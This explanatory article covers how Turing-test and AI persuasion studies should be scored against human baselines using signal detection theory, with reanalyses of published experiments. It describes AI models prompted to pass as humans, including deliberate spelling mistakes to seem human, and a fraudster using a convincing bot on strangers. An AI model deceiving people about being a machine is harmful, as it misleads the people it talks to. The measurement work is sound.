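# Measuring AI human-likeness, deception and persuasion against a human baseline

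## Why a pass rate means little without a human baseline

Experiments on the human-likeness of AI test whether people can tell an AI system's output from a person's. A judge examines a conversation, essay, photograph or voice and says whether it comes from a human, and the researchers count the answers. Related studies measure whether AI systems can change people's opinions. In both fields, the main result is usually a single percentage, which has no fixed meaning without a human baseline, the score real people get on the same task under the same conditions.

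In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), participants chatted by text for five minutes and then said whether the other party was a human or an AI. They called GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, human in 54% of conversations, and real people human in 67%. The 13-point gap is unlikely to be an accident of sampling, which suggests participants could partly tell the two apart. The 54% alone would have looked like random guessing. If real people had also scored 54%, GPT-4's score would have meant that the participants as a group were not telling the two apart at all.

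Real people score far below 100% because judges who know that they may be talking to a machine can come to suspect a person. *Human misidentification in Turing tests* presents transcripts from a 2012 event at Bletchley Park in which judges took hidden people for machines, an error known as the confederate effect. Jones and Bergen expect such errors to become more common as AI improves. Once judges believe that machines converse well, fluent talk no longer shows that they are talking to a person. The human baseline therefore changes with public expectations of AI, so a figure from an older study cannot replace one measured alongside the AI.

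### The imitation game and its two forms

Many of these experiments descend from the imitation game, or Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think. In the version the paper made famous, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, one human and one machine, and must then say which is which. The machine tries to be mistaken for the human, while the human tries to help the interrogator. Since the interrogator has to choose, every win for the machine is a loss for the human witness. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the human, and an interrogator who guesses at random will produce a win rate of about 50%.

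In the two-party form, the interrogator faces a single witness and labels it human or machine. The pass rate is the share of AI witnesses labeled "human". This form also goes back to Turing. Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, points to a chess experiment in Turing's 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory. A weak player faces one unseen opponent, either another weak player or a person working through a chess program on paper, and may find it hard to tell which. In the radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), Turing replaced the interrogator with a jury that judges many times, and sometimes the witness really is a man. A jury that met only machines could answer "machine" every time and be right.

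The two-party game is easier to run, and the AI's score does not depend on whether the human beside it is dull or evasive. But Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, argue that the three-party game is likely to be harder for the machine. The interrogator can compare it directly with a real person, whereas a judge in the two-party game has only a mental picture of how people behave. The interrogator also knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is human. A judge in the two-party game could call every witness human, which would give every AI system a pass rate of 100%.

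### Turing's own comparison

In Turing's opening example, a man and a woman are hidden from an interrogator, who must work out which is which while the man pretends to be the woman. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked, without naming a percentage, whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. A machine that fooled the interrogator in three games out of ten would match men who did the same, but it would fall well short of men who succeeded in half their games.

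Not everyone accepts that the man-and-woman game has this function; Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges called it a red herring. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in an introduction to Turing's essay, replies that the game is part of the protocol for scoring the test, and Proudfoot reads it the same way. Turing's wording supports them, since he wrote that his questions about the two games replace the question of whether machines can think. But he was not consistent, because later in the essay he asks only whether a computer could play "satisfactorily", with a man as the other witness, and does not mention the earlier comparison again.

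Turing's baseline is a man who is himself an impostor, so comparing a machine with him shows whether it deceives as well as a person does. In current experiments, the human witness is usually just what he or she claims to be, and the baseline is how often judges believe an honest person. Comparing a machine with that baseline shows whether judges accept it as readily as they accept a real person.

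### How a forecast became a pass mark

The 30% figure that later caught on comes from another part of the essay. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes of questioning, and so would err at least 30% of the time. This was a forecast of progress. An interrogator who is right 70% of the time when choosing between two witnesses still does much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

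In June 2014 the University of Reading treated the forecast as a rule. Its press release, *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), stated that a computer passes if judges mistake it for a human more than 30% of the time in five-minute conversations, and announced that a program named Eugene Goostman had done so at the Royal Society in London. Five programs took part, and each faced all 30 judges. Goostman convinced ten judges, or 33%. Nine would have been exactly 30%, which was not enough to pass. *Can machines think?*, by the organisers Warwick and Shah, describes the event as a three-party test, in which each judge talked to a program and a hidden human at the same time. The press release did not report how often judges recognised the humans.

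Within days, Copeland objected in HuffPost's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test* that the organisers had confused Turing's prediction about the year 2000 with his condition for passing. He added that Turing did not expect a machine to pass until at least 2050. That date comes from a 1952 broadcast in which Turing said it would take "at least 100 years" if no questions were barred, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. A remark from 1952 cannot settle what Turing meant in his 1950 essay, but the essay also supports Copeland's reading, because the only standard it sets is the comparison with the man-and-woman game. When Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) ran that game in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, interrogators were right only 43% of the time, so a machine that fooled 30% or 33% of them would have done far worse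 than the human impostors.

Other critics doubted that 30% meant much even as a milestone. *No the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) argues that a five-minute conversation is a much simpler test than the one Turing proposed, and that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned users' statements into questions, had arguably met the forecast decades earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that the program PC Therapist fooled half of its judges in 1991, in a trial too small to support any general conclusion.

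The Goostman program posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, and its developer, Vladimir Veselov, explained that the age made gaps in its knowledge reasonable. Judges may well have forgiven answers that would have exposed a program posing as an adult. They would presumably have forgiven the same answers from a real boy, so the natural baseline for this program was a real 13-year-old writing in a second language.

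### Why 50%, and what it leaves out

Many researchers have since moved to a pass mark of 50%. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that began in 1991, set a precedent in 1994, when it began offering a silver medal to any program that convinced half of the jury, as Temtsin and colleagues recount. The usual justification, given by Jones and Bergen, is that at 50% interrogators identify the machine no better than chance.

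In the three-party game, 50% is a sound benchmark because exactly one witness is human and the interrogator must pick one, so blind guessing gives 50% whatever the interrogator's habits. The two-party game has no such fixed benchmark. A judge who cannot tell people from machines, but who supposes that most witnesses are people, might answer "human" 70% of the time, giving the AI a 70% pass rate. A more suspicious judge who is equally unable to tell them apart might give it 30%. Neither figure measures how human-like the AI is. Testing the same judges on real people would reveal the problem, because each judge would call them human at the same rate as the AI. The AI's score in a two-party game should therefore be compared with the human score, whatever that is.

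### Three claims that studies run together

Reports of these experiments move easily between three claims of very different strength.

The most modest claim is that judges often take the AI for a human. A pass rate is enough to support this claim, and for some purposes the pass rate is all that matters. For example, a fraudster who contacts thousands of strangers only needs a program that convinces enough of them, even if a real person would convince more.

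A stronger claim is that judges take the AI for a human *as often as they take people for human*. Supporting it requires both rates from the same task, and enough trials to show that they are close. GPT-4's 54% supports the modest claim, but judges took people for human 67% of the time, which counts against the stronger one.

An average win rate cannot establish the most ambitious claim, that no judge could tell the human and the machine apart. Suppose that half of the interrogators in a three-party experiment always pick the human and the other half always pick the machine. The win rate is 50%, as if everyone had guessed, yet every interrogator is separating the witnesses perfectly, and half of them have the labels the wrong way round. Other judges with more time or better questions might also succeed where these did not. Jones and Bergen write that a good score in the two-party game shows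 a machine to be "easily mistaken for a human", whereas 50% in the three-party game makes it "indistinguishable from one". The three-party result is the stronger evidence, as they say, but "indistinguishable" can safely be applied only to the interrogators they tested. They suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology to find out whether anyone can reliably tell the difference.

### The parallel with persuasion

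Persuasion experiments have a similar problem. Participants typically rate their agreement with a statement, read a message or hold a conversation, and then rate the statement again. Researchers compare the change with that in a control group that received no persuasion. Suppose an AI system moves opinion by four points on a 100-point scale. This shows that it can persuade, but judging whether it persuades as well as people do requires a comparison with human persuaders given the same topic, audience and amount of time. A four-point change would be ordinary if people also achieved four points, but remarkable if they achieved only one.

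The choice of human baseline matters at least as much for persuasion as it did for the 13-year-old boy. An AI that persuades better than volunteers writing for a small fee may not persuade better than professional campaigners. A claim that AI persuades "better than humans" is therefore incomplete without details of which humans it was compared with and what incentive they had to persuade.

### Truth and answer

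In the two-party game, the witness is either a human or an AI, and the answer is either "human" or "AI", so there are four possible outcomes. The table below gives Jones and Bergen's figures for each. The human is the target to detect, so calling a human "human" is a hit and calling an AI "human" is a false alarm.

| The witness was | Judges answered "human" | Judges answered "AI" |
|---|---|---|
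| A person | 67% (hits) | 33% (misses) |
| GPT-4 | 54% (false alarms) | 46% (correct rejections) |

The pass rate is how often judges say "human" about the AI. It rises if the AI becomes more convincing, but also if judges become readier to say "human" about anyone. Only judgments of real people can help separate these explanations, because a general readiness to say "human" raises real people's scores as well.

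A judge's tendency to favour one answer is called bias, and it is separate from the ability to tell people from AI systems. A trusting judge who meets 100 people and 100 AI systems might call 95 of the people and 60 of the AI systems human. This judge is biased, having answered "human" 155 times out of 200, but still gave that answer far more often to people than to AI systems. A suspicious judge might call only 50 of the people and 10 of the AI systems human. This judge is biased towards answering "AI" but can also tell the two groups apart fairly well. A third judge who calls 50 of each group human has no bias but cannot tell the groups apart.

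The trusting judge looks the worst of the three on pass rates alone, because 60% of the AI systems passed with that judge, compared with 50% with the judge who was guessing.

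## Signal detection theory and the separation of ability from bias

Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate gives 35 points for the trusting judge and 40 for the suspicious one, so the suspicious judge looks slightly better at telling people from machines. Signal detection theory, a statistical model of decisions based on uncertain evidence, scores ability and bias separately. On ability, the trusting judge scores higher, with 1.39 to the suspicious judge's 1.28.

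The main idea behind these scores is older than the theory. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces it to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that the same weight feels slightly different each time a person lifts it. A 20-gram weight usually feels heavier than an 18-gram weight, but random variation sometimes reverses the order. A researcher can use the frequency of that mistake to work out how far apart the two average sensations are, relative to how much the sensations vary. In 1927 Louis Thurstone applied the same reasoning to attributes that have no physical scale, such as the appeal of a brand. Human-likeness also has no physical scale. By the 1950s, psychologists had extended the method from comparisons of two items to judgments of one item at a time.

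### Two distributions and a cut-off

The model assumes that every conversation, text or photograph gives the judge some amount of evidence that it comes from a human. The amount varies from item to item because some people write stiffly, some AI replies are charming, and the judge's attention wanders. Over many items, the evidence from people forms one normal distribution and the evidence from AI systems forms another. If the judge can tell them apart at all, the human distribution is centred higher on the evidence scale, but the two overlap. The judge sets a cut-off on this scale and answers "human" whenever the evidence exceeds it.

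The hit rate is the share of the human distribution that lies above the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the AI distribution above the same point. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example in which the two means are two standard deviations apart. A cut-off half a standard deviation above the lower mean produces a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 31%. Moving the cut-off to the left raises both rates, and moving it to the right lowers both. A judge can raise the hit rate and lower the false-alarm rate together only if the distributions overlap less.

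Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. To calculate it, we use a function, z, that turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The inverse function, Φ, turns a position back into a percentage. A difference of ten percentage points changes z more near the ends of the percentage scale than in the middle. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.25 to z, while going from 85% to 95% adds 0.61. This is why the trusting judge's 35 points give a higher d' than the suspicious judge's 40.

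Suppose that the AI distribution has its mean at 0, the human distribution has its mean at d', both have a standard deviation of 1, and the cut-off is at k. The hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F are then

H = Φ(d' − k) and F = Φ(−k).

Applying z to both sides gives z(H) = d' − k and z(F) = −k. When one is subtracted from the other, k disappears:

d' = z(H) − z(F).

Sensitivity therefore does not depend on where the judge puts the cut-off, provided that the assumptions about the two distributions hold.

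The criterion, c, measures bias as the distance between the cut-off and the point midway between the two means. The midpoint is at d'/2, so

c = k − d'/2 = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2.

A judge with a c of zero favours neither answer. A judge with a negative c leans towards "human", and one with a positive c leans towards "AI". The trusting judge has a c of −0.95 and the suspicious judge a c of 0.64.

Some researchers treat the AI item as the target, so a hit means correctly identifying an AI item. In the notation used here, their hit rate is 1 − F and their false-alarm rate is 1 − H. Switching conventions leaves d' unchanged and reverses the sign of c.

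### Two studies with the same sensitivity

In a hypothetical example, two research groups test the same AI system with different judges. In Study A, judges call real people human 80% of the time and the AI 65% of the time. In Study B, the figures are 50% and 32%.

| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Real people called human (H) | 80% | 50% |
| AI called human (F, the pass rate) | 65% | 32% |
| z(H) | 0.84 | 0.00 |
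| z(F) | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| Sensitivity (d') | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.61 | 0.23 |
| Correct answers, with equal numbers of people and AI systems | 57.5% | 59% |

The judges in Studies A and B were equally good at telling the AI from people, with a sensitivity of about 0.46 in both studies. Yet if the pass mark were 50%, the AI would pass comfortably in Study A and fail badly in Study B. The whole difference in pass rates comes from the criterion, because the judges in Study A were much readier to answer "human" about anyone. Someone who saw only the pass rates might wrongly conclude that one country's judges were better at detecting the AI.

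The percentage of correct answers depends on bias as well as ability. Wixted compares two people trying to recognise faces they have seen before. One correctly identifies 84% of the old faces and 84% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones, for 74% correct overall. The second person seems to have a worse memory, but d' is about 2 for both.

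In 1949, before signal detection theory existed, the president of the Radiological Society of North America reported that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, which colleagues found disturbing and mysterious. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this was partly because some radiologists needed less evidence than others before they reported disease. Similarly, factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion for calling an item faulty has become stricter, so remedies for failing eyesight or attention would not help.

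### An older measure of bias

Many studies report bias as β (beta), the height of the human distribution at the cut-off divided by the height of the AI distribution there. A β of 1 means no bias, and a β below 1 means a leaning towards "human". Its natural logarithm has a simple formula:

ln β = [z(F)² − z(H)²]/2 = c × d'.

The second step follows from factorising the difference of two squares. This step also shows a weakness of β in this field, where d' is often small. As d' approaches zero, so does c × d', and β therefore approaches 1 however biased the judge is. Suppose a judge calls 71% of people and 69% of AI systems human. The judge leans towards "human", with a c of −0.52, but d' is only 0.06, so β is 0.97, close to the neutral value of 1.

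When the distributions nearly coincide, their heights are nearly equal everywhere, so the ratio cannot be used to locate the cut-off. For the same reason, Study A's β of 0.76 suggests a milder bias than its c of −0.61. Stanislaw and Todorov note that many authors now prefer c, partly because changes in d' do not affect it.

### Choosing between two candidates

In a forced-choice task, such as the three-party imitation game, the judge sees one human and one AI candidate. The classic account of how people choose is the difference model, in which the judge picks whichever candidate gives stronger evidence of being human.

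The judge is right whenever the evidence from the human exceeds the evidence from the AI. On average it does so by d'. The two amounts vary independently, each with a variance of 1, and the variance of a difference between independent quantities is the sum of their variances. The difference therefore has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The share of such a distribution lying above zero is

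accuracy = Φ(d'/√2),

and turning the formula round gives

d' = √2 × z(accuracy).

With a d' of 0.46, the predicted accuracy is about 63% in both Study A and Study B. The AI's win rate would therefore be about 37% with either group of judges, although its pass rates were 65% in Study A and 32% in Study B.

If an unbiased judge with the same sensitivity labeled one candidate at a time, their accuracy would be only Φ(d'/2), or 59%. Comparing raw accuracy between the two designs is misleading because a forced choice gives the judge evidence from two candidates instead of one. This arithmetic supports Jones and Bergen's argument that the three-party game is likely to be harder for the machine.

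Forced choice removes the human/AI criterion, because adding the same amount of trust to both candidates leaves the difference between them unchanged.

It does not remove a preference for one position, such as the left-hand window or the first text. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* calls this position bias, to distinguish it from the criterion bias that arises when people judge one item at a time. To correct for it, researchers can treat "left" as the positive answer. H becomes the share of games with the human on the left in which the judge picks left, and F the share of games with the human on the right in which the judge also picks left. If the judge picks left whenever the left-hand evidence exceeds the right-hand evidence by more than k, then

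z(H) = (d' − k)/√2 and z(F) = (−d' − k)/√2.

Subtracting gives z(H) − z(F) = √2 × d', and so

d' = [z(H) − z(F)]/√2.

Pallier's *computing discriminability a d and bias with r* gives a short program that includes the same division by √2. The program follows the 1991 edition of *Detection Theory*, a standard handbook whose third edition is by Hautus, Macmillan and Creelman.

A judge with a d' of 0.46 and a strong preference for the left might pick the left-hand candidate in 80% of games when the human is on the left and in 58% when the AI is. The AI then wins 58% of its games on the left and 20% on the right. If the experimenters always put the AI on the left, they would report that it beat real people, although the judge can partly tell the two apart. With the sides balanced, the judge's accuracy is 61%, instead of the 63% an unbiased judge with the same d' would reach. The simple formula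 would then put d' at 0.40, while the corrected formula recovers the true value.

Forced choice also doesn't protect against wrong beliefs about how people and machines behave. Suppose that judges take spelling mistakes as a sign of a human, and that the AI's developers have told it to make more of them than people do. The AI will then tend to seem more human than the person, and d' will be negative. If judges pick the AI as the human in 70% of games, their accuracy is 30% and d' is −0.74. Stanislaw and Todorov attribute negative values to chance or to people mixing up the response keys, which are the likely causes when the task is to hear a faint tone. In judgments of human-likeness, a false belief shared by most judges can produce a large negative value that more trials won't remove. The judges in this example are responding to a real difference between people and the AI, but they interpret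 it the wrong way round.

### Do people choose as the model assumes?

The √2 in these formulas depends on the difference model, for which the evidence is mixed. Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008), in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, re-analysed 17 experiments from three laboratories in which people saw or heard two stimuli in succession. They found little support for the claims that such tasks are free of bias and leave sensitivity unchanged. In their own experiment, they compared forced choice with two successive yes/no judgments and rejected the √2 relationship. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011) also reports strong and widespread order effects in published data. It considers whether people are sometimes undecided, instead of having a fixed preference for one interval.

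People might choose in other ways. A judge who looks at only one candidate would be right at most 59% of the time in Studies A and B, no more often than in the single-stimulus task. Another judge might label each candidate separately and guess whenever both labels are the same. This judge's accuracy would be (1 + H − F)/2, which is 57.5% with Study A's rates and 59% with Study B's. Forced choice would not remove the criterion for this judge.

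Pritchett and Murray (2015), in *Classification images reveal decision variables and strategies in forced choice tasks*, tested these possibilities more directly. They hid faint disks in random visual noise, worked out which parts of the image influenced each observer, and used this to estimate how much evidence the observer had received from each stimulus on every trial. In one experiment, three observers each completed 9,900 trials in which they judged whether a black or a white disk had come first. The difference model best accounted for their choices. In another, nine observers judged which of two side-by-side disks was brighter, and none of the standard models fitted. The results were consistent with a difference model in which observers also monitored irrelevant parts of the display, but other explanations were possible.

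These experiments used brief flashes and trained observers. An interrogator in an imitation game can switch between two conversations, which may make them easier to compare, or spend most of the time on one witness. The prediction of 63% is therefore a reasonable estimate, and a score of 59% would not show that the judges had become worse at recognising the AI. Comparisons between two forced-choice experiments are safer than conversions from one design to the other, as long as the judges approach the task in much the same way.

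### Base rates and payoffs

A judge can be biased and still make good decisions. When one answer is correct more often than the other, or one kind of mistake is worse, the best cut-off is no longer the midpoint.

Suppose a share p of witnesses are human, and the evidence from one witness is L times as likely if the witness is human as if it is an AI. The odds that this witness is human are L × p/(1 − p). A judge is right most often by answering "human" when these odds exceed 1, which happens when L exceeds (1 − p)/p. The best β is therefore (1 − p)/p, and the best c is the logarithm of that value divided by d'.

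If half the witnesses are human, the best β is 1 and the best c is 0. If three-quarters are human, the best β is one-third. For judges with a d' of 2, the best c is then −0.55, and they should call about a third of the AI systems human. For judges with a d' of 0.46, the best c is −2.39, and they should call 98% of the AI systems human. These weaker judges have such poor evidence that they can hardly do better than assume every witness is human, so the AI's 98% pass rate would be the result of sensible judging.

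In a single-stimulus study, judges' answers can therefore depend on the proportion of witnesses who are human and on what judges believe that proportion to be. In a forced-choice study, every trial contains exactly one human, so the only base rate that can affect the answers is how often the human appears in each position.

Payoffs also shift the best criterion. If correct answers cost nothing, the best β is (1 − p)/p times the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Suppose a bank's staff have a d' of 2 and receive equal numbers of calls from customers and AI impostors. Accepting an impostor (a false alarm) costs the bank nine times as much as turning away a customer (a miss), so the best β is 9 and the best c is 1.10. Staff who used that criterion would accept only 2% of the impostors but turn away 54% of the customers.

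Stanislaw and Todorov cite jury research in which different definitions of reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. Jurors also required more evidence when the penalty was severe. By the same reasoning, telling judges to watch out for machines may lower an AI's pass rate without making the judges better at spotting it.

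### Confidence ratings and the ROC curve

A "human" or "AI" answer shows only which side of the judge's cut-off the evidence fell on. Judges can give much more information by rating their confidence, for example from 1 (certainly AI) to 6 (certainly human). Researchers can then analyze the ratings as if the judge had used several cut-offs. They calculate the hit and false-alarm rates with ratings of 2 or more counted as "human", then 3 or more, and so on up to 6, which gives five pairs of rates.

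The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the judge's cut-off varies. A strict cut-off puts the judge near the bottom left, where both rates are low, and a lenient one near the top right, where both are high. If the judge cannot tell people from AI systems, the two rates are always equal and the points lie on the diagonal. The curve bulges further towards the top left for better judges.

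The area under the curve measures sensitivity across all cut-offs. It is 0.5 for a judge with no ability, 1 for a perfect judge, and below 0.5 for a judge who reverses the labels. The area also equals the accuracy the judge would have in an unbiased forced choice, because both are the probability that a randomly chosen human item gives stronger evidence of being human than a randomly chosen AI item. Stanislaw and Todorov credit this result to Green and Swets, whose 1966 book established the theory in psychology. A study that shows judges one candidate at a time can therefore use their ratings to predict a win rate without assuming normal distributions, though it must still assume that judges compare candidates as the difference model describes.

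### When the distributions differ in width

The formula for d' assumes that human and AI items vary equally, but there is no reason they should. An AI system may write much the same way every time, while people range from eloquent to barely coherent. Or the system's answers may be mostly convincing, with a few absurd failures.

Stanislaw and Todorov give a hypothetical example in which one person rates 50 signal items (here, human items) and 25 noise items (here, AI items) on a six-point scale. The table gives the results at each possible cut-off.

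| Ratings counted as "human" | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 | 99% | 68% | 1.86 | −1.40 |
| 3 to 6 | 92% | 44% | 1.56 | −0.63 |
| 4 to 6 | 76% | 40% | 0.96 | −0.23 |
| 5 to 6 | 60% | 28% | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 6 only | 36% | 2% | 1.70 | 1.21 |

All five rows describe the same person and the same items, so d' should be constant, but it ranges from 0.84 to 1.86 because the noise items vary more than the signal items. If their standard deviations were equal, a plot of z(H) against z(F) would be a line with a slope of 1. Here the slope is 1.28, which means that the standard deviation of the noise items is 1.28 times that of the signal items. The area under the fitted ROC curve is Φ(intercept/√(1 + slope²)), or 0.82, and it remains valid when the standard deviations differ.

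The claim that sensitivity was equal in Studies A and B depends on the same assumption. If AI items varied 1.3 times as much as human items, the four percentages would correspond to forced-choice accuracies of 58% in A and 64% in B, and the judges in B would be better. One hit rate and one false-alarm rate are not enough to determine which assumption about variability is right. Stanislaw and Todorov suggest that researchers who mainly want to measure sensitivity consider using ratings or forced choice instead of yes/no tasks. When a study reports only those two rates, small differences in d' between groups with very different criteria deserve little weight.

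### Perfect scores and groups of judges

A judge who calls all ten people human has a hit rate of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. The usual remedy replaces a rate of 100% with (n − 0.5)/n and a rate of 0% with 0.5/n, where n is the number of items of that kind. The loglinear correction instead adds 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms and 1 to the numbers of human and AI items, even when no rate is 0% or 100%. If the judge also called four out of ten AI systems human, both methods give a d' of about 1.9. With 100 items of each kind and the same percentages, the usual remedy gives 2.8. The higher value is reasonable, since a perfect hit rate on 100 items is stronger evidence of ability than a perfect hit rate on ten, but the difference makes short and long tests hard to compare.

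Perfect scores are common when each judge sees only a few items, so researchers often pool everyone's answers before calculating d', but this can distort the result. The trusting judge and the suspicious judge have d' scores of 1.39 and 1.28. If each sees the same number of items, their combined hit and false-alarm rates are 72.5% and 35%, which give a d' of 0.98. The pooled figure is lower than either judge's own because the difference between their criteria looks like extra noise. Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling only when judges have similar biases and similar sensitivity. When some judges have a positive d' and others a negative one, the pooled figure can be zero even though every judge can separate people from AI systems.

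*Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) recommends multilevel models instead, which analyse every answer together while allowing judges to differ. In a common version, the probability of answering "human" is

Φ(−c + d' × x),

where x is ½ for a human item and −½ for an AI item. These values give the same hit and false-alarm rates as the basic model. The researchers then let c and d' vary from judge to judge and estimate both the average and the spread. They can also allow for differences between items, since one unusually robotic person or one unusually convincing AI text may affect the answers of many judges. Even this model needs several answers from each judge before it can separate differences in ability from differences in bias.

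### What a change in the criterion can mean

A judge's tendency to answer "human", which c measures, can reflect either a policy the judge has adopted or the fact that everything looked more human, and researchers easily assume the first. Suppose that a chat platform delays every reply and removes all formatting, so that people and AI systems both seem more natural. The two distributions move to the right by the same amount, while the judge's cut-off stays where it was. The judge then answers "human" more often for both people and AI systems, so d' stays the same and c falls, just as they would if the judge had relaxed the cut-off.

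Witt, Taylor and colleagues demonstrated this in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, using the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter when they point inwards. They simulated ten observers classifying lines as long or short. Lines with outward tails appeared 13% longer to the observers and lines with inward tails 13% shorter, while the cut-off stayed at 6 cm. The tails changed c but not d', even though the simulated illusion was entirely perceptual. Simulating a change in the cut-off instead gave similar results. Several published studies had concluded from such a pattern that an effect was on decisions rather than perception, but either could have produced it.

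Witt and colleagues make an exception for experiments in which only one distribution moves. They argue that the change in perception will then appear in d', and c will reflect only the judge's decision rule. This does not hold for c as defined here, because moving one distribution also moves the midpoint from which c is measured. Suppose developers improve the AI in Study A so that its pass rate rises from 65% to 75%, while judges still call 80% of people human. Then d' falls from 0.46 to 0.17 and c changes from −0.61 to −0.76. These figures would arise if the judges kept the same cut-off and the AI became more convincing, even though the change in c would suggest that the judges became more lenient. The unchanged 80% favours the same cut-off, since a more lenient one would normally have raised the share of real people judged human too.

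## Judging one candidate at a time

The two-party test in which GPT-4 scored 54% also included two weaker AI witnesses. Jones and Bergen recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. About a fifth were witnesses who tried to persuade their interrogators that they were human. Each of the others questioned one witness, either a person, GPT-4, the older OpenAI model GPT-3.5, or ELIZA. The researchers prompted both OpenAI models to play a laconic young person who used slang, made spelling mistakes and did not take the game very seriously.

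Interrogators called GPT-3.5 human in 50% of its games and ELIZA in 22%. The table combines each AI's rate with the 67% for people, and its last column gives the win rate that the difference model predicts if interrogators had to choose between that AI and a person.

| AI witness | Pass rate | d' | c | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 54% | 0.34 | −0.27 | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 0.44 | −0.22 | 38% |
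| ELIZA | 22% | 1.21 | 0.17 | 20% |

The interrogators were much better at recognising ELIZA than GPT-4, but even GPT-4 would probably lose more games than it won against real people. The values of c differ even though the interrogators did not know which program they might meet, because a less convincing AI shifts the midpoint.

The estimate for GPT-4 is less certain than Jones and Bergen report. They found a significant difference between people and GPT-4 (p = 0.017). The percentages correspond to 68 of 101 people and 54 of 100 GPT-4 witnesses, and the same kind of test on those counts gives p = 0.054. The published test statistic instead matches a comparison of people with GPT-3.5. For GPT-4, the 95% confidence interval for d' runs from about 0 to 0.7.

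*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) provides firmer evidence from an earlier and larger experiment, a public online version of the game with 4,730 analysed conversations. With the best prompt, GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of 855 games, while interrogators judged people to be human in 66% of 793 games. These rates give a d' of 0.42 for GPT-4, compared with 1.18 for ELIZA, which passed in 22% of its games. Both values are close to those from 2024, so interrogators could probably tell GPT-4 from people slightly better than chance.

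Players' criterion could also shift during the public game. When few people were online, some players met one AI after another, and their feedback suggested they had come to expect a machine. The researchers removed 2,104 games in which the interrogator had faced an AI three times in a row. In the remaining games, players became more accurate with practice, with both human and AI witnesses. Growing suspicion alone would have made them better at recognising AI systems and worse at recognising people, so their sensitivity must have improved.

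When Jones and Bergen published the 2024 experiment in 2025, they added a replication with undergraduates. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model given the same prompt, passed in 77% of games, compared with 71% for people. This gives a d' of −0.19 and a predicted win rate of 55%. The human rate was only four points higher than in the first experiment, so a greater readiness to answer "human" explains little of the AI's 23-point rise. But the model and the participants both changed, so we can't tell which mattered more. It would also take about 400 games with each kind of witness to make chance an unlikely explanation for the AI's six-point lead over people.

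### The argument over the 50% mark

Jones and Bergen concluded that GPT-4 had passed their 2024 test because its score did not differ significantly from 50%. They argued that 50% is a suitable benchmark for testing whether people online can reliably recognise other humans. But they acknowledged that a score near 50% could also come from interrogators who clicked at random, or from an experiment too small to detect a difference.

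To address this, they used ELIZA as a check. Before collecting data, they decided that GPT-4 would pass only if ELIZA scored significantly below 50% and GPT-4 did not. ELIZA's 22% met the first condition. They also reported that interrogators who called GPT-4 human were 73% confident on average, which suggests that these interrogators were not just guessing.

Jones and Bergen raised the main objection in their own 2023 paper, which is that a silent witness might score 50% because interrogators would have to guess without evidence. Matching the human baseline would be a stricter test, and GPT-4 did not meet it with any of the prompts. They worried that this test might be unfair, since the AI has to deceive while people only need to be honest. That is a good reason not to treat the comparison as a contest of skill, but it does not matter if the purpose is to find out whether interrogators can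 tell people from machines.

The ELIZA check shows that the interrogators were paying attention, but it does not justify a pass mark of 50%. If the sensitivities in the table stayed the same and only the criterion changed, suspicious interrogators who call half of the people human would call GPT-4 human 37% of the time and ELIZA 11%. Trusting interrogators who call 80% of the people human would call GPT-4 human 69% of the time and ELIZA 36%. ELIZA falls below 50% with both groups, so the check succeeds both times, but GPT-4 fails with the first group and passes with the second.

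### Ten million guesses

By far the largest two-party test is an online game that AI21 Labs released in 2023. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 1.5 million people made over 10 million guesses in the game's first month. Players chatted for two minutes with another player or a bot, then guessed which it was. The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4, and had names, jobs and personalities. Some made spelling mistakes, and some left the chat if a player was offensive.

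Players guessed correctly in 68% of games overall, in 73% of games with a human partner and in 60% of games with a bot. They therefore called bots human 40% of the time, which gives a d' of 0.87, a c of −0.18 and a predicted win rate of 27%. The bots were easier to recognise than GPT-4 was in Jones and Bergen's experiments.

Jannai and colleagues compare the 68% with Turing's forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time. But the overall figure depends on the share of partners who were people. The three percentages imply that this share was about 62%. If it had been 90%, players with the same ability and habits would have been right in 72% of games.

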